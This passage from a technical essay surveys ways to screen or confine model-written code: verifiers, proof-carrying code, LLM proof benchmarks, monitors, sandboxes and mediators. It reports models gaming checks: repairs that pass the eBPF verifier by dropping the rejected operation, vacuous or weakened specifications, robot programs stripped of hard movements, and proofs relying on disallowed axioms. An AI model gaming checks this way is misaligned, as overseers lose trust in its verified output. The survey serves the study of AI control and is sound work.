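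Partly because of Spectre and the verifier's bugs, the Linux kernel and the major distributions have moved away from letting ordinary users load eBPF programs. Jia and colleagues describe the verifier's current aim as preventing programming errors, not stopping malicious authors. The verifier therefore relies on a second safeguard, that only administrators may submit programs. A screen for a coding agent's output must either make a similar assumption, that the model isn't malicious, or withstand more than the kernel's developers now expect the verifier to.

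### Programs that language models repair

Zheng and colleagues also tested how well language models repair eBPF programs. They gave three models 75 faulty programs with the verifier's log, and each model had one attempt per program. In a second test, the models received a report from the researchers' tool *bpfix* instead of the log. The log ends at the instruction where the verifier stopped, while bpfix looks for the earlier point where the verifier lost the information it needed. Some repairs didn't reach the verifier, mostly because they didn't compile.

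| Model | Information | Reached the verifier | Accepted | Accepted and passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | Log | 74 | 64 | 28 |
| GLM 5.2 | bpfix | 74 | 69 | 38 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Log | 72 | 53 | 22 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | bpfix | 74 | 64 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Log | 65 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | bpfix | 61 | 22 | 8 |

With the log, the verifier accepted 86% of the repairs it received from GLM 5.2 and 74% of those from Qwen3.6, but only 5% of those from the much smaller Qwen2.5. Every task started from a faulty program, so acceptance rates may differ when a model writes a new one. The results also don't show how many of the rejected repairs were safe.

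When GLM 5.2 and Qwen3.6 were given the log, more than half of their repairs that the verifier accepted failed tests of whether the program still worked as intended. The verifier's policy doesn't cover whether a program does its job, so a repair can satisfy it by leaving out the operation that caused the rejection.

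## The view that the author should supply a proof

Verifiers often flag a safe program because they can't find the right invariant in time, even if the program's author knows it. One response is to make the author find a proof and submit it with the program. The screen then only has to check the proof, as the kernel does in Sun's extension of the eBPF verifier.

Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, so an author can spend an hour on a proof that a screen checks in milliseconds. The host (the computer that will run the program) needs to trust only a small checker, as with the kernel and Sun's solver.

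### Proof-carrying code

George Necula and Peter Lee introduced this method, *proof-carrying code*, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), and Necula developed it in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). It has five steps:

1. The host publishes its policy and the rules of logic that a proof may use.
2. The author writes the program and adds an invariant for each loop.
3. A fixed procedure turns the program, the invariants and the policy into a formula. If the formula is true, the program keeps the policy.
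4. The author proves the formula and attaches the invariants and the proof to the program as a *certificate*.
5. The host derives the formula again from the program it received and checks that the certificate proves it.

The host derives the formula itself, so the author can't substitute an easier one. If somebody alters the program on its way to the host, the formula usually changes too. The host then flags the program unless the old proof still works, in which case the altered program is also safe.

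Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that pick out network packets inside the kernel. They wrote the filters in assembly language and certified that each one used memory correctly. The host took 1 to 3 milliseconds to check a certificate, and the filter then ran at full speed with no run-time checks.

Each step of a proof applies one rule of the logic, so checking time depends mainly on the lengths of the program and the certificate. Some modern logics also allow a step that consists of running a calculation and checking its result. Even a short certificate can therefore take a long time to check, so the host must count the time spent on these calculations toward the time limit.

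*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) applies the idea to skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for AI agents. Each skill declares which kinds of operation it may perform, such as writing files, and comes with evidence that its scripts perform no others. The host can recheck the evidence without trusting whoever produced it. No such evidence is possible for the language model that uses the skill, so the host checks each of the model's requests as it arrives.

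### A loop invariant as a certificate

Here again is the safe script that k-induction couldn't prove without an invariant:

```
folder = "/work"
while more_names():
    name = next_name()             # a file name without slashes
    if name ends with ".tmp":
        delete(folder + "/" + name)
```

Suppose the author supplies the invariant folder = "/work". The host then has three statements to check:

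```
Start:   before the first round, folder = "/work"
Round:   if folder = "/work" before a round, it still is afterwards
Policy:  if folder = "/work", any path the round deletes lies in /work
```

The first statement follows from the first line of the script, and the second holds because nothing in the loop changes `folder`. The third also requires that the name contain no slashes. A comment is not evidence of this, so the author must either also certify `next_name` or add a test for slashes. Each statement concerns at most one round of the loop, so the certificate covers any number of names.

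A solver can prove statements as simple as these on its own, so here the author only has to send the invariant. For harder programs, the author must also write out the steps of the proof. The earlier script that makes exactly 100 deletions needs the invariant "left + deleted = 100 and left ≥ 0", which the interval analysis could not express.

A bad certificate can't cause a miss. If the author claims that `folder = "/tmp"`, the first check fails. If the author claims only that `folder` contains some text, which is true but useless, the third check fails. The host flags the script in both cases.

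### Safe programs that the host still flags

Some safe programs have no certificate in the chosen logic. If they all had one, a computer could decide whether any program is safe by trying every certificate while simulating the program. It would eventually find either a proof or a violation, but Rice's theorem rules out such a general procedure. Pérez-Acle's program, which searches for a certificate of its own safety, is an example of a safe program without a certificate.

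Other safe programs have a certificate that is too long to check within the budget. The host cannot calculate how large a budget would be enough. Suppose there were a computable function f such that every program of n characters that had a certificate had one of at most f(n) characters. A screen could then try all texts of up to f(n) characters and accept the program if one of them was a valid certificate. This screen would always stop, and it would be sound as long as the logic was sound.

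The program Q from the section on fixed budgets runs a screen on its own text and deletes a file only if the screen accepts. The new screen must flag its version of Q, so Q stops without deleting anything. But a step-by-step record of that run is a proof that Q is safe. Q therefore has a certificate, so it has one within the limit, and the screen should have accepted it. This contradiction shows that f doesn't exist.

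The same construction gives short programs that need enormous proofs. If the screen tries all certificates of up to 10¹⁰⁰ characters, Q may be only a few thousand characters long, most of them for the checker, yet its shortest certificate is longer than 10¹⁰⁰ characters. A stronger logic might prove Q safe in a few lines, but the same construction would give another program that needs an enormous proof in that logic.

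A third reason, which probably matters much more in everyday screening, is that a short certificate exists but the author doesn't find it. The host can't tell this case from one where the program is harmful. *Vero* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can build verified software, counts a task as solved only if the agent proves every required property, because a missing proof may likewise mean that the code is wrong.

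### The argument for demanding proofs from AI

Human authors have rarely found proofs worth the effort. As Wu, Roberts and colleagues (2026) note in *MAGS*, the proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years. The proof is about 200,000 lines long, for 8,700 lines of C. If language models can write proofs, the objection that they take too much effort is much weaker.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, go further and argue that proof is the only way to guarantee control of AI more capable than people. People might be unable to follow such a system's reasoning, but a simple checker can still verify its proofs. However intelligent the system is, it can't prove a false formula in a sound logic.

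*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework with the three parts this would require: a world model, which describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate. For the clean-up script, the world model describes what the delete instruction does to the disk, and the specification is the policy about /work.

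The main weakness of the proposal is that a proof can't show that its own premises are true. There is no formula for "never harm humans". Nobody has a complete model of a hospital or a city either, so a proof about an AI's effects there would depend on assumptions that only observation can test. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for uncertainty in the model and for certificates that put an upper bound on the probability of harm instead of ruling it out, but the bound is only as reliable as the model.

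Both problems are much smaller for a script that deletes files. The policy fits on one line, and people designed the file system and documented how it works. The case for certificates is therefore much stronger for screening code than for controlling an AI's effects on the wider world.

### How often models find proofs

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models by giving them formal specifications and asking for a program with a proof. Each model had five attempts per task, or ten for one especially hard set, and received the checker's error messages after each failure. The tasks were in Dafny, Verus (which checks Rust programs) and Lean. Dafny and Verus pass most of the reasoning to a solver, and the author adds invariants and hints. In Lean, the author constructs the proof in more detail.

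| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | Claude Opus 4.1: 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | GPT-5: 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | GPT-5: 17.9% | 26.8% |

The paper's headline figures are in the last column, and no single model achieved them. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Verus is harder than Dafny partly because authors must handle numeric overflow. They also suggest that models had learned Lean mainly from mathematics.

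Results in Lean have improved a lot since then. In Bursuc and colleagues' test, GPT-5 solved 14.3% of the 189 tasks in the Verina benchmark. *P³* (2026) reports 77.2% for GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark. The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-5.5 worked as a coding agent and used a method that plans the program and the proof together. With the same method, it solved only 18.5% of a set of tasks taken from real software libraries.

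The gap between the languages may also be closing. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) set the same 77 classical algorithms in all three languages, and Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3% of them in Dafny. Later that year, *P³* reported that Claude Opus 4.7 solved 48.1% of them in Lean.

Writing a proof is much harder for models than writing the code. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,006 programming competition problems in Rust, using Verus as the checker. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems. When given correct code and a correct specification, it produced an accepted proof on the first attempt for only 13.8%. Ten rounds of repair raised the figure to 48.5% on a subset of 200 problems. When it had to write the specification, code and proof from an English description, it succeeded on 6.8%. These figures may already be out of date, since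 *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), written by the developers of a new verifier, claims to have solved the benchmark.

All these benchmarks require a proof that the program computes the right answer. A safety policy usually requires much less. To certify the clean-up script, for example, the author doesn't have to prove that it finds every temporary file.

### Certificates for scripts and agents

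*MAGS* is closer to screening, because its certificates concern only safety. Wu and colleagues took 100 routines for graphics processors, 100 short Python scripts that work with files and other programs, and 20 programs for robot arms. Agents first wrote a formal description of the library calls available in each area. People audited a random 20% of these descriptions, and the researchers then froze the descriptions so that no agent could make a proof easier by weakening the rules. Other agents translated each program into Dafny, repaired it until Dafny accepted it, and compiled the result back.

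Dafny accepted all 220 programs, but 18 of the 100 Python scripts failed when Wu and colleagues ran independent security tests on them. Most of the failures involved privileged access or several processes running at once, which the proofs didn't cover because the formal model of the machine didn't fully describe them. For a screen, these failures are misses, and 18% is far worse than the handful of wrong proofs in SV-COMP. However, the scripts came from a benchmark of security weaknesses, so ordinary scripts would probably fail less often.

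The method is also slow. A Python script took 36 minutes and cost $9 on average, and times ranged from 11 to 204 minutes. Wu and colleagues recommend it for high-risk programs, not routine coding. For the clean-up script, a check before each deletion is quicker. Certificates are more useful where such a check would slow the program down too much or nobody knows how to write one.

Danial and Khan (2026), in *TrustedCode*, ran a much smaller test. They asked Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, to translate ten Python functions into the language of the Why3 verifier, add specifications and repair any errors, with at most ten attempts per function. Functions without loops took 1.5 attempts on average, and those with while-loops took 5.5. Adding up a list took all ten attempts, and the model never managed to prove bubble sort, a simple sorting method. About half of the errors came from gaps in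 the model's knowledge, mainly of Why3's libraries, so they reflect its unfamiliarity with the tool more than the difficulty of the proofs. When a specification became too hard to prove, the model tended to switch to the simplest one available.

In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a policy function that checks each action before the agent performs it, along with formal constraints on that function. A verifier proves that the function satisfies the constraints. The agent's own code remains unproved, so the method requires one proof per policy instead of one per script. In tests with four models, no attack on the agent succeeded.

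The proof may not have caused that result. A second language model that judged each action also stopped every attack, although the agents then completed fewer tasks (40% instead of 63% with Gemini 2.5 Flash). When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before they added formal verification. They also warn that a language model writes the constraints, so the user must check that these match what they meant.

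### Proofs of the wrong statement

If the author also writes the specification, a valid proof may establish nothing useful. Here is a specification for version A of the clean-up script, which deletes every .tmp file on a list without checking where it is:

```
Safe(path):
    true

clean_up(names):
    guarantees: Safe(path) for every path it deletes
```

Safe is true of every path, so this specification is *vacuous*. Version A satisfies it, and so does a script that erases the whole disk. Other mistakes are harder to notice. If Safe(path) means that the path starts with "/work", the specification also allows a script to delete /work-old/notes.tmp. An author could also add the assumption that every name on the list lies in /work. The proof would then be valid, but it would assume what the screen is supposed to check.

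*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three "surfaces" where verified code can fail. The verifier may reject the proof. It may accept a proof that has no connection to the separate specification. Or the proof may refer to the specification, but the specification doesn't capture what the user wanted.

To detect a missing connection, they wrote a check for Dafny programs that takes less than 10 milliseconds per component. It requires at least one guarantee about the program's result, and at least one of these guarantees must mention something that the specification file defines. They applied it to programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote with an existing method for producing verified Python:

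| Set of problems | Accepted by Dafny | Accepted programs with any guarantee | Accepted programs that pass the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.9% | 2.3% |

For around nine in ten of the "verified" programs, then, Dafny had proved only basic properties, such as that the program finishes, and nothing about its result. The model may have left out guarantees because the example in its prompt had none, so this doesn't show that it can't write them.

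The check is only a rough filter. It would pass the vacuous specification above, because the guarantee mentions Safe, but would reject a meaningful guarantee that spelled out the condition without using a name from the specification file. Vempaty and colleagues therefore stress that failing the check doesn't prove that a specification is vacuous.

They also built their own system, in which every certificate must pass the check. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are one likely cause, but errors in translation or in the tests could also cause these failures.

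Human review doesn't catch every weak specification either. After experts had reviewed the specifications in *VeriContest*, Xie and colleagues turned most of them into programs and ran these on deliberately wrong answers. This exposed 60 incomplete specifications. One, for finding the first and last positions of a number in a list, accepted −9 and −8 as positions. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of solved tasks and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak.

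A specification can also be impossible to satisfy, which causes a false alarm instead of a miss. In *WybeCoder* (2026), most of the models proved that no program could meet 12 of the specifications in Verina. A correct specification may still leave out something users need. *AxDafny* (2026) reports that an agent produced verified solutions to 52 of 100 competition problems of medium difficulty, but only 6 passed the competition's tests. Of the rest, 44 were too slow and 2 used too much memory.

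As with the repaired eBPF programs, proving a program safe doesn't show that it still does its job. In *MAGS*, all 20 robot programs were free of collisions after the repairs, but none did its task as well as before. The agents had often removed the movements that were hard to prove safe. After the researchers added conditions for success, 11 of the 20 kept their original performance.

Authors can also cheat with *axioms*, statements that a proof may use without proving them. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 solved 100 out of 100 Lean problems under the benchmark's own rules, but only 89 without disallowed axioms. Such an axiom may be true, but the host would have to trust it. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) counts a Lean proof only if it passes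 five checks, including that the agent hasn't changed the statement and that the proof uses no new axioms.

Proof-carrying code avoids most of these problems because the host writes the policy and derives the formula. The clean-up script's author can't redefine Safe or assume that the list is harmless. A person still has to check the policy and the model of the file system, but one careful review can cover every script the host receives. If the AI model writes a new specification for each script, somebody has to review each specification, which may take longer than reading the script.

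## The view that programs should be confined, not predicted

A proof, like the analyses in earlier sections, has to establish what a program will do before it runs. Many systems engineers consider this unnecessary for most policies. They instead restrict what the program can do and stop it at the first forbidden step. Operating systems have protected users' files from other users this way for decades.

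Confinement easily handles some of the programs that were hardest to screen, because nobody needs to know beforehand whether they are safe. The Goldbach program deletes notes.tmp if it finds an even number that isn't the sum of two primes. Under confinement it can run, and if it ever finds such a number, the operating system blocks the deletion. Q, which runs a screen on its own text, can run to completion because it never attempts a forbidden deletion.

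### Policies that a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered a monitor that observes each step a program is about to take and can do nothing except halt the program. He showed that such a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three requirements:

1. It judges each run separately, because the monitor observes only one run.
2. Once a run has broken it, nothing the program does later can put this right. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't allow a violation in the hope of a later repair.
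3. Every violation shows after finitely many steps, because the monitor has to act at some step.

Policies that meet all three requirements are safety properties, so such a monitor enforces only safety properties. The policy about /work meets all three, but "Unlock the database before finishing" fails the second. A run that has just locked the database violates that policy if it stops there, but can still comply by unlocking the database before it finishes. The monitor could prevent violations only by forbidding the lock. The confidentiality policy from an earlier section fails the first requirement because it compares two runs.

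A monitor may have to remember part of the run. One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states:

| State | Program reads a file | Program sends a message | Program does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read yet | Allow, and change to "file read" | Allow | Allow |
| File read | Allow | Halt | Allow |

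Most of a program's steps are allowed and don't change the monitor's state, so the monitor can ignore them. It has to act only when the program calls the operating system to read a file or send a message, which keeps the overhead low.

The rule is probably meant to keep the contents of files from leaking, but it is stricter than that purpose requires. A program that reads a settings file and then sends an unrelated message leaks nothing, but the monitor halts it. This isn't strictly a false alarm, because the program did break the rule, but it looks like one to the user, and a larger budget won't help. The rule can also be too weak in practice. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and the monitor has to recognise them all.

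Monitors can't enforce even some safety properties. Schneider's example is a policy that nobody may have to wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource, such as a locked database. A monitor can detect a violation as soon as the time is up, but it can't prevent one, because halting the program that holds the lock doesn't stop the clock. If the policy counts execution steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it, because a halted program takes no more steps. But the database might then stay locked forever without violating the policy, even though the policy was meant to prevent long waits.

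### Static analysis, monitoring and rewriting

In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider compared monitoring with two methods that act before the run. The first is static analysis, which they define as any procedure that always stops and then accepts or rejects the program. This definition includes simulation for a fixed number of steps, so it covers every screen. The second is *program rewriting*, which changes a program so that it can't break the policy.

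| Method | Policies it can enforce exactly | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Those that an algorithm can decide for every program | The program finishes within 100 steps |
| Monitoring | Safety properties whose violations the monitor can recognise and prevent in time | The program never writes to the disk's boot sector |
| Rewriting | Many of the above, and some policies that compare several runs | The program behaves as if a secret file did not exist |

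In the first example, a program can read at most 100 symbols of input in 100 steps, so an analyser can simulate it on every input of that length. This always gives the right answer, but even with only two possible symbols there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ inputs. If no algorithm can decide a policy, static analysis has to enforce a stricter one. For example, it could enforce "the program eventually finishes" by accepting only programs that finish within 100 steps.

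The boot sector is the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts. Deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever write there is as hard as the halting problem, so no static analysis can exactly enforce a ban on such writes. A monitor instead intervenes when the program is about to write there.

Waiting can also mean that the monitor intervenes too late. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to programs and can't take it back. When a program signals that it has finished with the resource, the service lends it to another one. The monitor should block the signal if the program might use the resource again, but it can't determine whether that is so. It can detect the problem only when the first program uses the resource again, and by then two programs have it. Schneider's earlier theory had included this policy among those a monitor might enforce.

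In the third example, a directory contains a file whose existence must stay secret. The policy requires a program to behave exactly as it would if the file weren't there. No monitor can enforce this, because it would have to compare the actual run with one that never takes place. A rewriter can replace every request for the directory's contents with a request that leaves out the secret file. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer react to it. The rewriter does this without determining which programs would have reacted to the file.

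Hamlen and colleagues require that a rewritten program always obey the policy, and that it behave the same way as the original if the original obeyed the policy. Adding the /work condition to every deletion in the clean-up script meets both requirements. This works for every script, safe or harmful, provided that the rewriter finds every deletion. It doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem, because the rewriter never determines whether the original script was safe. Finding that out would require determining whether the old and new scripts behave the same way, which is also undecidable.

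Rewriting has limits too. Hamlen and colleagues prove that no rewriter can enforce the policy "the program halts on at least one input", if two programs count as behaving alike when they halt on the same inputs. Suppose that there were such a rewriter, R. For any program M, let M′ be a program that takes a number i and an input x and runs M on x for i steps. M′ halts if M has halted by then, and otherwise loops forever. The following procedure would decide whether M halts on any input:

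1. The program R(M′) keeps the policy, so it halts on some number j and input y. Find such a pair by trying all pairs for more and more steps.
2. Run M on y for j steps. If M halts, the answer is yes.
3. If M doesn't halt, M′ loops forever on j and y although R(M′) halts. R has therefore changed the behaviour of M′, which it may do only if M′ halts on no input. In that case M halts on no input either, and the answer is no.

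No procedure can decide this question for every M, so R doesn't exist. Unlike the policy about /work, this policy requires a program to achieve something. Schneider illustrates the same difficulty for monitors with a sale. After the customer has paid, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver.

### Step limits in practice

A step limit needs only a simple monitor that counts down the remaining steps and halts the program at zero. Such limits protect several widely used systems from programs that might never finish.

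Browsers and servers use WebAssembly, a portable instruction format, to run untrusted code. Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly outside the browser, can give each program a supply of *fuel*. The program uses up fuel as it executes instructions, and Wasmtime stops it when the fuel runs out.

Ethereum is a network of computers that all execute the same programs, called contracts, and keep a shared record of the results. Every operation has a price in units called *gas*. Writing to permanent storage can cost thousands of times as much as a simple addition. Whoever starts a contract sets a limit on the gas and pays for what the contract uses. If the gas runs out, the network undoes the contract's changes but keeps the fee, because its computers have already done the work. A limit in seconds would not work, because a fast computer might finish a contract that a slow one had to abandon, and the two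 would then disagree about the result.

Hugging Face's smolagents, a software library for building AI agents, includes an interpreter that runs model-written Python one operation at a time and stops with an error after a set number of operations. This catches endless loops in the script. But a single call to a built-in routine can sort a list of a billion numbers, and the interpreter doesn't count the steps inside that routine. This kind of operation cap therefore needs a time limit as well.

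The limit in each of these systems only ensures that the run ends. It doesn't make the program harmless, because a forbidden deletion can happen before the limit, for example at the third step. If the software around a screen has already simulated the run up to the same limit, the simulation has covered every step the run can take, as an earlier section showed.

### Safe jobs stopped midway

Confinement produces a different kind of false alarm. A screen refuses to start a safe program, whereas a step limit may stop one halfway through, which can be worse. Here is a script that raises prices by 10%:

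```
for file in price_files():         # 1,000 files
    price = read(file)
    write(file, price * 1.10)
```

If the limit stops the script after 600 files, 600 prices are new and 400 are old. Running the script again with a higher limit would raise the first 600 prices a second time, for a total increase of 21%. The clean-up script is safer to rerun, since a second run would find only the files that the first had left.

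Hamlen and colleagues mention a reason to prefer static analysis where it works. It finds the fault before the job begins, while a monitor may have to roll back a partly completed job.

Letting the script work on a copy of the directory makes rollback possible. The surrounding software replaces the original with the copy only if the script finishes without a violation. If the price script stops after 600 files, the software discards the copy and the original prices stay the same. Many file systems can make such copies quickly because they store only the parts that differ. The software must also handle any changes the user makes to the original while the script is running.

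Ethereum can undo a contract's changes because they are all entries in its own records. An ordinary script may send an email or place an order, and nobody can reliably undo that. The software could hold such messages back until the script has finished, but this fails if the script needs a reply to continue. For example, a script that books a flight and then a hotel near the airport needs confirmation of the flight before it books the hotel.

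A monitor can also enforce more policies if it can hold operations back. To enforce "unlock the database before finishing", for example, it can hold back the lock and everything after it until the program requests the unlock, then carry out the whole sequence at once. If the program stops before then, the database is left unchanged. But the monitor has to give the program plausible results in the meantime, which usually means running it on a copy of the database.

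A monitor can also refuse a single operation and let the program continue. Schneider discusses this as an alternative to halting, and operating systems do it all the time. When a script tries to delete /home/ana/notes.tmp, for example, it receives an error and can move on to the next name. This is convenient, but it can do damage that would not have occurred without the monitor. Suppose a script copies each file to a backup directory outside /work and then deletes the original:

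```
for file in work_files():
    copy(file, "/backup")          # refused
    delete(file)                   # allowed
```

If the script ignores errors, it deletes every original without having made any backups, and the policy allows each deletion. A monitor that halted the script at the first refused copy would save the files.

### Trial runs in a sandbox

Analysts also use sandboxes to predict how a program will behave. They run an unknown program in a sealed environment for a few minutes and release it if nothing bad happens. Companies that analyse malware (harmful software) rely on these trial runs because they receive hundreds of thousands of new programs a day.

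Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues (2021), in *Does Every Second Count?*, first checked how long these trials last. They submitted a harmless test program that contacted their own server every ten seconds. Over the next month, 32 sandboxes ran it. Excluding sandboxes that altered the time the program measured, the runs lasted between 30 seconds and 4 minutes. Research papers had used run times from 30 seconds to an hour, mostly without giving a reason.

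Küchler and colleagues then ran about 100,000 Windows programs, 86,000 of them malicious, for up to 15 minutes each. They recorded every system call and every *basic block*, a stretch of instructions with no branch. They left out about a tenth of the programs because those did almost nothing. Of the remaining malicious programs, 72% ended within two minutes and 15% were still running at the 15-minute limit. For the harmless programs, the figures were 83% and 11%.

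The first two minutes contained 98% of the basic blocks that the programs ever executed. A machine-learning classifier was also most accurate at separating malicious programs from harmless ones when it used data from those two minutes. System calls were spread much more evenly over time. In its first three minutes, one randomly chosen malicious program ran over 90% of the code it ever executed but made only 16% of its system calls. Much of what malware does later therefore repeats what the same code has already done.

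The 98% is a share of what happened within 15 minutes, so it excludes anything that would have started later. Küchler and colleagues cite a less reassuring 2011 study that ran malware for up to an hour. The first five minutes revealed 95% of the network protocols the programs used, but only 23.6% of the addresses they contacted.

The programs also executed only about 10% to 40% of their code during the trials, and a different input might have led them into the rest. If a program finishes during the trial, the analyst has at least observed one complete run, but if it is still running, a clean trial doesn't show what it will do next. The study describes the habits of malware authors around 2020, which don't guarantee how any particular program will behave.

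Model-written scripts often finish within seconds, so a short trial may run them to completion. The trial's value then depends on whether the real run has the same inputs and environment.

### Confining coding agents

A coding agent on a developer's own computer usually runs its commands as ordinary processes, which the operating system can restrict directly. On Linux and macOS, the software around the agent can make /work the only directory where these processes may write. The restriction also applies to every program they start, so it holds whether a script deletes a file itself, calls another program to do it or assembles the command from pieces of text, cases that are hard to handle with static analysis.

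This restriction doesn't protect the files inside /work, which may hold months of the user's work. The user needs a backup of them that the agent can't change.

A virtual machine goes further by giving the agent a simulated computer with its own operating system. A program that exploits a fault in that system's kernel gains control of the simulated machine but not automatically of the real one. The user has to copy files in and results out, and the virtual machine confines a program only while it runs inside. If the agent writes a faulty program there and the user then runs it on the company's server, the virtual machine does not protect the server.

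Network controls limit which other machines the agent can reach, which can make it much less useful. Fischer and colleagues measured this effect with their research assistant, MuninAI. For each request, users can block all outside connections, allow only scholarly databases, or allow the whole web. The setting changed the assistant's accuracy on the same questions by 17 to 21 percentage points. A coding agent has different needs, but it often has to download software packages or read documentation. An allow-list of websites lets it do this but doesn't control what it sends to those sites.

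Some designs require human approval for the riskiest operations. In Metere's framework, a gate admits each request, denies it or refers it to a human. A person must approve every irreversible operation that an unverified skill requests. This may protect less than it seems to, since users of Claude Code approve nearly all the requests they see, by Anthropic's count.

All these measures depend on correct set-up, and in 2026 misconfigured or breached test environments let AI agents reach real systems.

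### Checking each operation against the request

Operating-system restrictions, virtual machines and network controls determine whether an operation is permitted, but a program can still do harm with permitted operations. In *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects*, Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler (2026) propose also checking whether each operation is the one somebody requested.

Their example is a *device driver*, the software through which an operating system controls a piece of hardware such as a disk. They imagine that a language model writes a new driver for each machine. The model may be malicious, and nobody can undo what the driver does to the disk. In their design, the driver therefore has no access to the disk at all. It only proposes commands, and a fixed, hand-written program called the *mediator* carries them out. A write to the disk goes like this:

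1. The operating system asks for 8 blocks of data to go from memory area B to the disk, starting at block 100. The mediator keeps this request.
2. The driver asks which places in the disk's queue are free. With the answer it receives a token that it can't forge and that is valid for one proposal.
3. The driver chooses a free place and proposes a complete command.
4. The mediator checks the token, compares the block number, length and memory area with the original request, and confirms that the chosen place is still free.
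5. If everything matches, the mediator sends the command to the disk and records the result. Otherwise nothing reaches the disk.

Suppose the request is to write to block 100, but the driver proposes to write to block 200. Block 200 exists, the driver may write to it, and the data comes from the right memory area, so a permission check would allow the write. The mediator rejects the command because the block doesn't match the request. The token prevents the driver from carrying out one request twice.

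Proof-carrying code could also rule out such a mistake, but every new version of the driver would need a new proof. The mediator's check depends on the specification of a write, which stays the same when the model rewrites the driver. Hu and colleagues don't claim that the mediator leaves less code to trust. They also accept that a system with proofs down to a reliable model of the machine would not need a mediator.

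The approach works only if the mediator can understand the operations it is checking. Hu and colleagues give six conditions for this:

| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | Each operation shows by itself what it is for | A command to a disk says "write", but a change to one block could be part of creating, renaming or removing a directory |
| Observable inputs | The mediator has all the information that the rule depends on | Whether a user may create a directory depends on the user's permissions, which are missing from a block write |
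| Correlatability | The mediator can tell which operations belong to the same request | Block writes for several requests may arrive mixed together and without labels |
| Completeness | No change to the outside world bypasses the mediator | The driver must not share writable memory with the rest of the system unless the mediator controls it |
| Enumerable outcomes | The specification lists every possible result | A write may succeed, fail or store only part of the data |
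| Explicit durability | The program has to ask for data to survive a crash | A disk may accept data and still lose it in a power cut, unless it receives a separate command to make the data permanent |

The first three conditions depend mostly on the level at which the mediator works. A mediator enforcing a policy about deletions should check requests such as "delete /work/a.tmp". If it received only the resulting changes to disk blocks, it would have to duplicate much of the file system to reconstruct the request.

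Hu and colleagues present their design in a position paper and have neither built nor measured it. Nobody yet knows how much it would slow a disk down, or whether the mediator would stay much smaller than the drivers it controls. The design is meant to guarantee that the operations carried out always follow a sequence the specification allows. A malicious driver could still do nothing, or always pick the worst of the permitted options. The mediator would also enforce any mistake in the specification.

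For model-written scripts, the specification is also the main obstacle. "Clear old files off the disk" doesn't specify which files to delete, so a mediator has nothing to check a deletion against. If the user instead asks to delete every .tmp file in /work that nobody has opened for 30 days, the mediator can check each proposed deletion by looking at one file. But a request that precise hardly needs a language model, since a few lines of trusted code could carry it out. The design is more useful where the right operation is hard to find and easy to check, as Hu and colleagues expect of a driver that has to manage a disk's queue efficiently.

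## The view that a measured error rate is enough

A check against the user's request works only if the request is precise, and proofs and sound analyses need a precise policy. Much of the software that now checks model-written code has neither a precise request nor a precise policy to work from. It lets some harmful programs through, and its developers try to measure how many. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) gives a common reason for relying on such checks. It presents Meta's open-source checks for AI agents as a last layer of defence, on the grounds that nobody has a deterministic solution to the risks.

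Sound screens also miss bugs in practice, as UAutomizer's wrong proofs and the eBPF verifier's vulnerabilities show. If every real screen misses something, a developer can reasonably choose the one whose misses and false alarms together do the least harm, which requires knowing the rates of both.

### Running a program up to a cutoff

The idea has a theoretical version for the halting problem. Calude and Stay (2006), in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, propose running a program for a calculated number of steps and, if it is still running, declaring that it never halts. The only possible mistake is to declare this of a program that would have halted later. In a screen, a policy violation takes the place of halting, so the screen simulates the program up to the cutoff and accepts it if it has not violated the policy by then. This is accepting by default, but with a calculated limit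 on the misses.

Calude and Dumitrescu (2018), in *A probabilistic anytime algorithm for the halting problem*, choose the cutoff based on the error ε they are willing to tolerate, such as 1%. The cutoff is the (1 − ε)-quantile of the running times, which is the smallest number of steps within which at least a share 1 − ε of all halting programs have halted. At most a share ε of the halting programs therefore run longer and get the wrong verdict.

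Calude and Stay describe a toy machine whose programs have three bits each:

| Program | Halts at step |
|---|---|
| 000 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 |
| 011 | 8 |
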